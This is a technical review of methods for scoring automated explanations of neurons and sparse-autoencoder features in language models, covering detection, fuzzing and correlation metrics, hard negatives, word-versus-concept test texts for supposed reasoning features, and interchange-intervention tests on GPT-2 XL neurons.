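Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which scores fall when an explanation becomes too broad or too narrow. They started with correct labels for each neuron, marking an input 1 if it contains the neuron's concept and 0 if it doesn't. The Missing Labels test simulates an explanation that is too narrow by changing about half of the 1s to 0s at random. The Extra Labels test simulates one that is too broad by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled.

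A damaged list should score lower than the correct one. For each metric, Oikarinen and colleagues counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used real neurons from vision and language models, along with simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A metric passed if the score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the test. These are the results on real neurons for the metrics most relevant here:

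| Metric | Score fell with labels removed | Score fell with labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, correlation on random inputs, cosine similarity, and two others that also combine precision and recall. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, failed the Extra Labels test, as did correlation on top-and-random inputs, which is OpenAI's simulation score. These three usually drop when an explanation becomes too narrow, but often barely change when it becomes too broad.

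The main reason is that many features are rarely active. Consider a feature that is either on or off and fires on a share $p$ of all texts. An explanation covers all of those texts and an equal number of others, so its precision is 0.5. It wrongly accepts a share $f = p/(1-p)$ of the texts that don't activate the feature. On a large random sample, its scores are

$$\mathrm{BA} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}} .$$

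Researchers usually test on a sample with far more positives than ordinary text contains. If half of the test texts are positives, the F1 score becomes $2/(2+f)$ and the correlation becomes $\sqrt{1-2p}$, while balanced accuracy doesn't change. For a correct explanation, every entry in this table would be 1:

| Feature fires on | Balanced accuracy | F1, random sample | Correlation, random sample | F1, half positives | Correlation, half positives |
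|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of texts | 0.944 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.894 |
| 1% of texts | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.704 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% of texts | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, an explanation can be wrong about half of the texts it covers and lose only 0.001 on the usual kinds of test. Changing the metric from balanced accuracy to F1 wouldn't help unless researchers also changed how they choose the texts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the choice of inputs also matters for correlation, which passed on random inputs but failed when half of the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations. They say this explains why Huang and colleagues found relatively low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI's method had rated highly.

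Testing on random texts is the obvious solution, but it is expensive. If a feature fires on one text in a thousand, a sample would need about 10,000 texts to include ten on which it fires. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama, testing 100,000 features on 10,000 texts each would cost about $59,000. Huang's method needs far fewer texts because it starts from phrases that the explanation covers, so every text tests precision.

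When real explanations are too broad, they include related things rather than random texts, as "animals" does for a neuron that fires only on dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

They also compared the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. With each metric, they scored every neuron against every explanation in a set, then measured how consistently correct pairs scored above incorrect ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation on random inputs got 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on top-and-random inputs 0.66.

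Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 here, even though it failed the Extra Labels test. Many of the incorrect pairs probably matched a neuron with an unrelated concept, and balanced accuracy can reject those. Noise may also partly explain the low figure for top-and-random sampling, because that version used only 50 inputs per neuron.

No metric can distinguish two explanations that give every test text the same label. If every text about reasoning in a test contains "therefore", and no other text does, then "reasoning" and "the word 'therefore'" will score the same on all 18 metrics. Distinguishing them requires texts that they label differently, such as the non-reasoning passages into which Ma and colleagues inserted words associated with reasoning.

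### One label for many features

An explanation can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. The 722 hand-labelled features that McCann examined have only 235 different labels between them. Only 129 features have a label to themselves, and the other 593 (82%) share theirs. McCann measures the remaining ambiguity as

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a ,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$ and $N$ is 722. A label that belongs to one feature adds nothing. "Plural nouns", which belongs to 101 features, adds $0.14 \times 6.66 \approx 0.93$ bits. The total is 2.85 bits, about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely features after reading the label.

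These figures probably overstate how often random features would share a label. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and McCann says that the collection contains many Gemma features from the same conceptual area. The count also combines two models and many layers, but someone looking up a feature already knows its model and layer. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer. The other 46 are each shared only by features in the same layer, so knowing the layer doesn't help to tell those features apart.

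People wrote all of these labels. McCann expects shared labels to be at least as common among machine-written explanations, but hasn't measured this. The human labels average three words, while many of the explanations that Paulo and colleagues print run to twenty or more. Exact matches between such long explanations are probably rare, but two of them could still cover the same things in different words, and a count of identical labels would miss that.

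A label like "plural nouns" also probably wouldn't score well on detection for all 101 features. McCann gives 0.95 as an example of the score it might get for any of them, but most passages of a few dozen tokens contain a plural noun. If a feature fires on plural nouns only in algebra, a scorer using this label would accept most of the random negatives, and the balanced accuracy would be close to 0.5. Fuzzing would probably give a higher score, because the scorer would only need to check that the marked words are plural nouns.

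Detection is more vulnerable when two features share a label that describes something rare. Suppose one feature fires in court rulings and the other in contracts, and both are labeled "legal language". Random negatives seldom contain either kind of text, so the label would score well for both features.

The remedy that McCann proposes, discrimination scoring, would lower the label's score in both cases. For a feature $f$, it works as follows:

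1. Find the $k$ other features whose active texts overlap most with those of $f$. The overlap is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, only $f$ fires on one text and only the neighbour fires on the other.
3. Give a judge model the explanation of $f$ and ask how likely $f$ is to fire on each text.
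4. Report the share of pairs in which the text that activates $f$ gets the higher probability.

In the legal example, each pair would contain a court ruling and a contract. The explanation "legal language" fits both texts, so the judge could only guess and would be right about half the time. "Court rulings" would score close to 1.

McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That estimate seems high, because 32 pairs contain 64 texts, while Paulo and colleagues had their scorer judge 200 texts per feature for detection. Finding the neighbours would take some extra computation, but only once per SAE.

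As McCann writes it, the formula counts a pair as correct only if the right text gets a strictly higher probability. A judge that gave both texts the same probability would therefore score 0 on that pair, although an uninformative label is meant to score about 0.5. Counting ties as half correct would fix this.

A harder problem arises when one feature is a special case of another. Suppose one feature fires on "stop" only after a negation and its neighbour fires on every "stop". Every text that activates the first also activates the second, so there are no pairs to draw, even though a good explanation should distinguish the first feature from the second.

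McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label. The label "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score, even for features that it describes correctly. An explainer could also easily avoid the penalty by accident. If it labeled one of the features "nouns in the plural", that label would be unique and get a full score, though it means the same thing.

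McCann hasn't run discrimination scoring, but others have tried similar ideas on machine-written explanations. EleutherAI drew counterexamples from features with similar directions in the SAE. It put the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that fire together. Paulo and colleagues cite this and another project to show that a significant fraction of explanations can't be used to tell very similar features apart.

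### Negatives that resemble the positives

Many of these problems come from random negatives, so the main response is to choose harder ones. Ma and colleagues do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, and report that negatives similar to the positives better reveal when an explanation is wrong and expose biases in existing methods.

They also changed how the explainer works. Each explanation has separate components, which suits features that fire on several different things. The explainer revises its explanation repeatedly, using a tree search to explore alternatives. Ma and colleagues found that the structured format and the tree search both improved the explanations. Hard negatives help with this revision because, if every example of "stop" includes a negation, the examples don't show whether the negation matters.

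The effect on scores can be large. If 50 of the 100 negatives for the "stop" feature contain "stop" without a negation, the balanced accuracy of "the word 'stop'" falls from nearly 1 to about 0.75, while "'stop' after a negation" still scores 1. If all 100 do, the broad explanation falls to 0.5.

A score on hard negatives has no fixed meaning, because a researcher can move the broad explanation's score anywhere between 0.5 and 1 by changing the number of hard negatives. The gap between two explanations' scores on the same texts is more informative than either score alone. Comparing the average scores of two SAEs is risky, because one may have harder negatives.

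The similarity measure also determines which mistakes the test can find. For the feature that fires on every "bank", negatives that are close in meaning would include texts about credit unions, and the explanation "financial institutions" would fail on them. But negatives that are close only in topic might not help with the "stop" feature, because texts similar in topic to "We won't stop at the red light" would mostly be about driving, and many wouldn't contain "stop". To show that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, the test needs negatives that contain the word in a different context.

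Texts that activate similar features can also serve as negatives, and they may catch both kinds of mistake. The nearest neighbours of a "bank" feature could include one that fires on other lenders and one that fires on riverside places. EleutherAI also considered finding similar texts with embeddings and asking a language model to write near misses. It expected the second to be difficult because models were not good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the near misses would still need checking. A text intended as a negative may activate the feature, and a correct explanation would then lose points for matching it. Running each text through the subject model shows whether the feature activates, without any judgement about meaning.

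## Test texts that separate words from meaning

Hard negatives can show that an explanation is too broad, but testing whether a feature responds to a word or to a concept takes two kinds of text, one with the word but not the concept and one with the concept but not the word. *Beyond Token Scale* gives an example of each for backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and trying another. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a word that often accompanies backtracking, but doesn't describe a change of approach. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without using "wait".

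Suppose a feature fires on ordinary passages in which someone says "wait" and then backtracks. The two new kinds of text can give four results:

| Fires on "wait" without backtracking | Fires on backtracking without "wait" | What the feature probably responds to |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the word |
| no | yes | the concept |
| yes | yes | either one |
| no | no | both together, or something else in the ordinary passages |

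Researchers need several texts of each kind, because in a single pair of sentences, the one without "wait" might contain some other word that the feature detects.

### Features that seemed to represent reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of text to test features that earlier researchers had taken to represent reasoning. Those researchers had chosen features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. The paper is titled *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and also circulates as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

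Ma and colleagues repeated this selection with two collections of written-out reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. For comparison, they used ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$,

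$$d = \frac{\bar a_R - \bar a_N}{s},$$

where $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups. Up to 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates for each configuration, meaning a particular model, layer and reasoning collection.

In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so their activations on reasoning and ordinary texts differed but overlapped considerably. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues picked candidates by AUROC instead, and the average AUROC was 0.667. This means a typical candidate was more active on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one only about two-thirds of the time.

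### Inserting a few tokens

To test whether words alone can activate a candidate, Ma and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on them.
2. Insert three of the top ten into a non-reasoning text, either at the start, spread through the text, or in place of random words. Other versions insert short sequences of two or three tokens, or add the words that usually come before a token.
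3. Compare 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, using $d$ again.
4. Classify the feature by the largest $d$ from any of the eight ways of inserting tokens.

The classes use conventional thresholds for large, medium and small effects, along with tests of statistical significance. The last column below converts the thresholds into the chance that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random unaltered one. The conversion assumes that both sets of activations follow bell curves with the same spread, which real activations don't, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

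| Cohen's $d$ | Class | Chance that the altered text is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 71% or more |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 64% to 71% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 56% to 64% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | below 56% |

The paper's headline figure of 45% to 90% of candidates activated by inserted tokens combines the top three classes. The average over the 14 main configurations is 74%, but only 44% of candidates showed a large effect, with a range from 23% to 66%. In a weakly token-driven feature, the inserted tokens have some effect but fall far short of reproducing the feature's behavior on reasoning text.

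The paper gives the same range for all 22 configurations, but its tables show a slightly wider one, from 43% to 96%. Two of the eight extra configurations ranked the candidates differently, and their figures were 95% and 96%. The other six used other models. On the two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates reacted to the tokens, and at most 8% showed a large effect. The result is therefore much stronger for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2.

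In eight of the 14 main configurations, the inserted tokens shifted the candidates' activations more, on average, than reasoning text did. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, the average $d$ was 1.40 for inserted tokens and 0.91 for the mathematics texts. This comparison favours the tokens somewhat, because it uses the best of eight ways to insert them and because a 64-token piece of reasoning may not contain any of the words that most activate the feature. Even so, if three words can shift a feature's activation as much as a passage of reasoning does, the passage's effect is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

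Among the main configurations, the tokens activated the smallest share of candidates (45%) in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with the mathematics texts. Average activation there was 550 on the altered texts and 558 on reasoning. The medians were further apart, at 69 and 144, so a few very active features probably account for much of the agreement between the averages.

The experiment compares altered texts with untouched ones, but not with texts that have three random words inserted. Any three out-of-place words might disturb a model's internal state, and in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 70% of features. Such disruption is unlikely to explain an average effect of 1.40, but it could explain some of the weak effects.

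### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features needed a different test because single words had little effect on them. Ma and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts marked with the feature's activations. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote counterexamples that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning of the feature's top-activating texts but changed their vocabulary and sentence structure.

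A counterexample succeeded if its activation was more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase succeeded if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once three of each had succeeded.

In the main configurations, this procedure covered 248 features. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. One activates on "I" in "First, I need to", whether the writer is about to define a technical term or catch their breath after running from the subway. Another activated on a worked answer about a child who gives away four of seven stickers. It also activated on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee, which began with a similar run of "effectively", "first" and "comprehensively". It did not activate when Gemini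 rewrote the sticker answer as arithmetic without the narration.

These examples are hard to reconcile with a feature that represents reasoning in general, but they don't all suggest a detector for single words. Gemini described several of the features as detecting a way of writing, such as first-person planning or sentences that state a purpose and then a necessary step. A feature like that is more abstract than a detector for "wait", and a label such as "the writer plans the next steps" might describe it well. It would then be correct for the feature not to activate on the plain arithmetic, because the paraphrase had removed the planning.

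Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one, the writer needs to check whether a car's tyres have enough air and decides to look up the recommended pressure on the door label. Many people would call that practical reasoning. If it is, the feature's response to it isn't a mistake.

The standard is also very strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of text and needed only three successes, so a feature that handled 94% of these deliberately difficult texts correctly could still fail. Ma and colleagues don't report running the test on features that clearly do represent a concept, which would have shown how demanding it is. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The result is good evidence that none of these features responds only to reasoning, but it doesn't show how close any of them comes to doing so.

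A small steering study by Ma and colleagues adds little. They increased the activity of each of three features inside Gemma 3 12B as it ran, and measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). On AIME, accuracy fell from about 27% to 20% with the first feature and to 10% with the second, but didn't change with the third. On GPQA, it fell from about 38% to 14%, 20% and 33% respectively.

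The abstract calls the changes "minimal", which is wrong for the first two features. Guessing among four options would give 25% on GPQA, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer. None of the features improved accuracy, but a feature could represent reasoning and still lower accuracy when set to twice its normal maximum. The paper advises against using steering results to decide whether a feature represents reasoning.

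### Why a sparsity penalty favours a repeated cue

Ma and colleagues base their theorem on the model $h = a v_1 + b g$, in which a cue such as "wait" is always the same and the varied phrasing $g$ spreads over $k-1$ other directions. Because all the directions are at right angles, the SAE's problem splits into a separate one for each direction. If the state has a component $x$ in some direction, the best coefficient $z$ minimises

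$$(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z| .$$

The solution moves $x$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and is exactly zero if $x$ was smaller than that to begin with. The cue's component is always $a$, so it survives as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The components of the variation have a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of directions grows, each component gets smaller while the threshold stays the same, and eventually almost all of them fall below it. If $z_i$ is the coefficient for direction $i$, the theorem puts a limit on the squared length that survives:

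$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

Here $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component. The earlier example had $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions of variation. With fewer or more directions, the share of the squared length that survives changes a great deal for the variation and not at all for the cue:

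| Directions of variation | $u$ | Variation kept | Theorem's upper limit | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 15% | 48% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.2% | 5.4% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.0006% | 0.007% | 64% |

Other SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the $K$ largest coefficients. For these, Ma and colleagues show that the share of the variation kept is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big).$$

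With 2,000 directions and $K = 20$, this is about 19%. The suppression is weaker than with the penalty, but if the cue is as strong as before, it is still almost certain to be among the 20.

The model gives the SAE exactly the right directions in advance, so it describes how a finished SAE encodes a state, not what an SAE learns in training. It also assumes that all directions are at right angles and that a cue is equally strong every time, which isn't true of real directions and cues.

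The most important assumption is that only the cue is constant. The mathematics does not require $v_1$ to stand for a word. If a language model had one direction that was active whenever it followed an argument, however the argument was phrased, the penalty would preserve that direction just as well. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours whatever stays the same. Only experiments can show whether that is a word or a meaning in a given language model.

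### Recognising backtracking without its usual words

If features track words rather than meaning because words recur in the same form at single tokens, features that describe longer stretches of text might track meaning better. *Beyond Token Scale* tests this idea on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper's Mean-Chunk SAE averages the model's internal states over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes the average. In a 128-token passage, a single "wait" contributes less than 1% of that average. The comparison includes two SAEs that encode every token separately: BatchTopK, a standard design, and Temporal, which also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features.

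The researchers had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and cause and effect. For each kind, they used 400 passages to pick the most selective feature in each SAE and held back the other 100. They counted a passage as detected if the feature's activation exceeded a cutoff, which they set so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents reached it. The language model then wrote two new versions of each held-back passage. The cue-free version had the same kind of reasoning and a similar topic, but none of the words usually used for that reasoning. The cue-only version kept the topic and some of those words, but dropped the reasoning.

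Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the cue-free passages about backtracking, while the features from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. Temporal had the highest detection rate of any SAE in the study on the original passages, averaged over all five kinds of reasoning, so an ordinary test would have rated its features best.

The paper also combines the two controls into one number. If $R$ is the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and $F$ is the share of cue-only passages that it wrongly detects, the combined figure is

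$$G = \tfrac12\big(R + (1-F)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(R-F) .$$

A feature that never fires gets 50%. Averaged over the five kinds of reasoning, BatchTopK got 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Temporal's features therefore fired on cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones, as we would expect from word detectors. Joint-Chunk, an SAE that encodes a passage's average and also predicts the neighbouring passage's average, got between 59% and 64% in three further versions. Its features fired on cue-free passages 18 to 28 points more often than on cue-only ones, so they responded more to the reasoning than to the cue words but were far from reliable.

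The comparison is unfair to the token-level SAEs in one respect. The cue-free passages leave out the words that activated the token-level features, and the cue-only passages include them. The researchers did not adjust for words that might activate the chunk-level features. They defend this choice by saying they want to find reasoning that lacks the obvious words. But the choice makes the test stronger evidence that the token-level features depend on words than that Mean-Chunk's do not. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature could still depend on vocabulary spread through a passage, such as words for obstacles and alternatives.

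Part of the difference could also come from how the researchers scored long passages. A token-level feature counted as firing if any one of several hundred tokens exceeded the cutoff. When they averaged activations over 128-token stretches and set a new cutoff, BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its correct rejection rate on the cue-only passages rose by 24 points. Temporal's results changed by at most five points, so its dependence on words doesn't seem to come from the scoring.

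### How reliably a feature fires on similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, study a related question, which is how often new texts activate a feature when they are written to resemble texts that already do. They call this rate the feature's sensitivity. They give GPT-4.1 mini 15 short extracts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and have it write ten more that share whatever the extracts have in common. The model isn't given an explanation of the feature, so a wrong explanation can't affect the result.

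They applied this test to an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were common enough and fired reliably enough on short extracts to test. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with SAEBench's automated interpretability score. Among the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

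The new texts seem to have been good enough for the test. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature with extracts that had activated it, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the extracts, close to the 83% for real activating texts.

A feature can have a high interpretability score and low sensitivity because random negative examples seldom resemble the positive ones. Low sensitivity means the explanation has low precision, since a natural description of the extracts also covers many texts that don't activate the feature.

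However, this measure doesn't separate words from meaning. The prompt marks the tokens that activate the feature, so the writer is likely to reuse them. In the paper's illustration, a feature responds to watermelons, and every text contains the word "watermelon". A feature that detected only that word would have a sensitivity close to 1. Tian and colleagues could separate the two simply by forbidding the marked words and asking for texts with the same meaning.

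Sensitivity can still show that a score is misleading about a whole SAE. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, whereas SAEBench's interpretability scores rise with width. The sensitivity figures exclude 51% of the sampled features in the narrowest SAEs and 79% in the widest, so they mostly describe common features that need little context.

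A feature can miss a similar text for reasons other than dependence on words. A general feature for mathematics may not activate because a narrower one for algebra activates instead, a problem called feature absorption. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so a slight change of wording can push a feature just below the cutoff. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that failures on reworded text in such SAEs are concentrated in rare features, and that a feature's distance from the cutoff predicts them. The cutoff is less likely to explain the failures Ma and colleagues found, because they paraphrased the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

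### From features to scores

None of these experiments tests automated scores on texts that separate words from meaning. Ma and colleagues show that features picked by contrast shouldn't be called "reasoning features", but researchers chose that name based on how they had selected the features. An explainer model that saw the same features might have written "the phrase 'First, I need to'", which would have deserved a high score. *Beyond Token Scale* also used its cue-free and cue-only passages to test features rather than explanations.

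Reaching the scores would take one more experiment:

1. Take features whose automated explanations name a concept and score well on an ordinary test.
2. For each, write texts that contain the feature's top tokens without the concept, and texts that express the concept without those tokens.
3. Run all of them through the subject model and record which ones activate the feature.
4. Give a scorer the explanation and the new texts, and compare its answers with the record.
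5. Repeat step 4 with a rival explanation that only lists the feature's top tokens.

If a feature detects "wait" and its explanation is "someone changes a plan", a scorer that follows the explanation will get every new text wrong, while the list of tokens will get them all right. If the feature represents changes of plan, the results will be reversed. The share of high-scoring explanations that do worse than the list on these texts would show how often the ordinary score rewards an explanation for naming a concept when the feature detects only the concept's usual words.

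Generation scoring, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also uses, comes close to separating words from meaning, because a model given an overly broad explanation will write some texts that don't activate the feature. But a model writing about someone changing a plan may well use the word "wait", which would activate a feature that detects only that word. Banning the feature's top tokens from the generated texts would fix this. When Tian and colleagues added automated explanations to their prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to overly general descriptions.

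Parkhamchuk and Payne had the explainer write the texts that separate words from meaning. Their explainer was an agent, a language model with tools, that could test its own hypotheses about features in Gemma 2 2B. For one feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not activate on them, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

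This extra work didn't raise the scores. On 27 features, the agent's explanations averaged 81% on detection, compared with 85% for explanations that the delphi library produced without any such tests. Explanations by human experts, who could also write their own test texts, averaged 58%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better and blame the scorer for the low result, but they judged the explanations by their own criteria, not on a separate set of texts.

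One of their examples does suggest the scorer was at fault. For a feature that fires in "so far", the short explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Random texts rarely contain either phrase, so the wider coverage should have barely lowered the score. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably had trouble applying the more complicated wording. The same could happen in the proposed experiment, where a conceptual explanation might score lower than a list of tokens only because a list is easier to apply. A stronger scorer would reduce that risk, and so would including some features known to represent a concept, for which the conceptual explanation should score higher.

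## Encoded or used: intervention tests on neurons

Even if an explanation passes every test on new texts, the model may not use the neuron. Information is encoded in a neuron if it can be read from the neuron's activations, and it is used if the model's later computation depends on it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised earlier studies for overlooking this difference. Those studies usually trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's activations, and ranked neurons by how much they helped it. Antverg and Belinkov showed that the information a probe can find isn't the same as the information the model uses. Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores have the same limitation because they depend only on activations.

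### What a full-stop neuron might be for

The activations of OpenAI's full-stop neuron can't settle whether it prompts a capital letter or counts sentences, because of the way a neuron works. If $x$ is the model's state at one token, the neuron computes

$$a = g(u \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $a\,v$ to the state that later layers read. Here $g$ is a fixed function, $u$ and $b$ are the neuron's input weights, and $v$ is its list of output weights. The activation $a$ doesn't depend on $v$ at all.

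Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical input weights but different output weights. They have the same activation on every token, so any explanation gets the same score for both. Yet one could make capital letters more likely while the other adds to a count. If a neuron's output weights $v$ were zero, it would have no effect on the rest of the model, but the explanation "fires on full stops" would still score perfectly.

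A researcher could tell these cases apart by intervening on the neurons. Setting the capitalising neuron to zero at a full stop should make capitalised words less likely as the next token. Setting the counting neuron to zero might not affect the next word, but it could cause a mistake later in a text that numbers its sentences. A null result would be harder to interpret, since other neurons might have the same effect.

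### Swapping activations between prompts

Setting neurons to zero can give misleading results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, with a median deviation of 0.12 compared with a median size of 2.53. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

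Huang and colleagues used a swap of this kind, called an interchange intervention, to test OpenAI's explanations. For a neuron with the explanation "years", it would run as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right. Here the prompt is "The year after Y is", and the right answer is Y + 1.
2. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
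3. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. The model computes everything else as usual.
4. Look at the answer. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in this task.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the source prompt's answer:

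$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs where the altered run on the base gives the source's answer}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

The same test works for a group of neurons if the researcher swaps all their activations at once.

An IIA can be above zero even when the swap has no effect. In one of the tasks, the model continues "Alice didn't come because" with "she" or "he" to match the name. If half the names are female and the researcher pairs prompts at random, about half the pairs already have the same answer, so a swap that did nothing would get an IIA of about 50%. Researchers therefore need to compare the IIA for the chosen neurons with the IIA for random ones.

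### Choosing neurons by their explanations

Huang and colleagues picked six concepts that between them cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL, or 27% of the total. They wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of all explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting units; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Past tense; transitive and intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
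| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Past tense after "last night"; giving the next day |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its subject; matching a pronoun to its noun |

For each task, they filled the template with at least 30 words or phrases from the concept, checked that GPT-2 XL answered correctly every time, and formed 256 random pairs. In the first 24 layers, they swapped activations at the concept's tokens, such as the digits of a year. In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

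They then ranked the neurons in three ways and, for each ranking, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them. One ranking was random. Another started with the neurons that had the highest-scoring explanations for the concept. The third, which they call the token-activation correlation, favoured neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens in the test prompts.

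Neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations still did far worse than token tracking. Huang and colleagues point out that someone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well choosing at random.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still 1,280 neurons, because GPT-2 XL has 6,400 per layer. In the middle and later layers, neurons showed effects only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers at once. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

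The comparison put explanations for rare concepts at a disadvantage. If 0.1% of explanations are about plurals, an average layer has only six or seven such neurons, but the smallest group in the test contained 64. At least nine-tenths of an average "plural" group must therefore have had explanations about something else. This problem affects numbers least, which may be why they were the exception. But the neurons chosen for verbs showed no advantage over random neurons, although verbs, at 9% of explanations, should also have been common enough to show one.

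Most of the explanations in the test also had fairly low scores. Only roughly 1,700 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, an average of 35 per layer across all concepts, so a group of 64 neurons for one concept would usually have to include many that scored lower. The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's explanations were a poor guide to which neurons matter for a task, but weaker evidence about the few explanations with very high scores.

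### Why tracking words worked

The token-tracking measure ignores what a neuron does and what a word means, beyond the list of words that belong to the concept. It still found the causally relevant neurons much better than GPT-4's explanations did. A neuron can evidently both track words and have a causal role, and in these tasks we should expect the two to occur together. To name the capital of Canada, the model has to pass on the information that the prompt contains "Canada" and not "France". First-layer neurons that respond to the country's name are an obvious place to look for that information.

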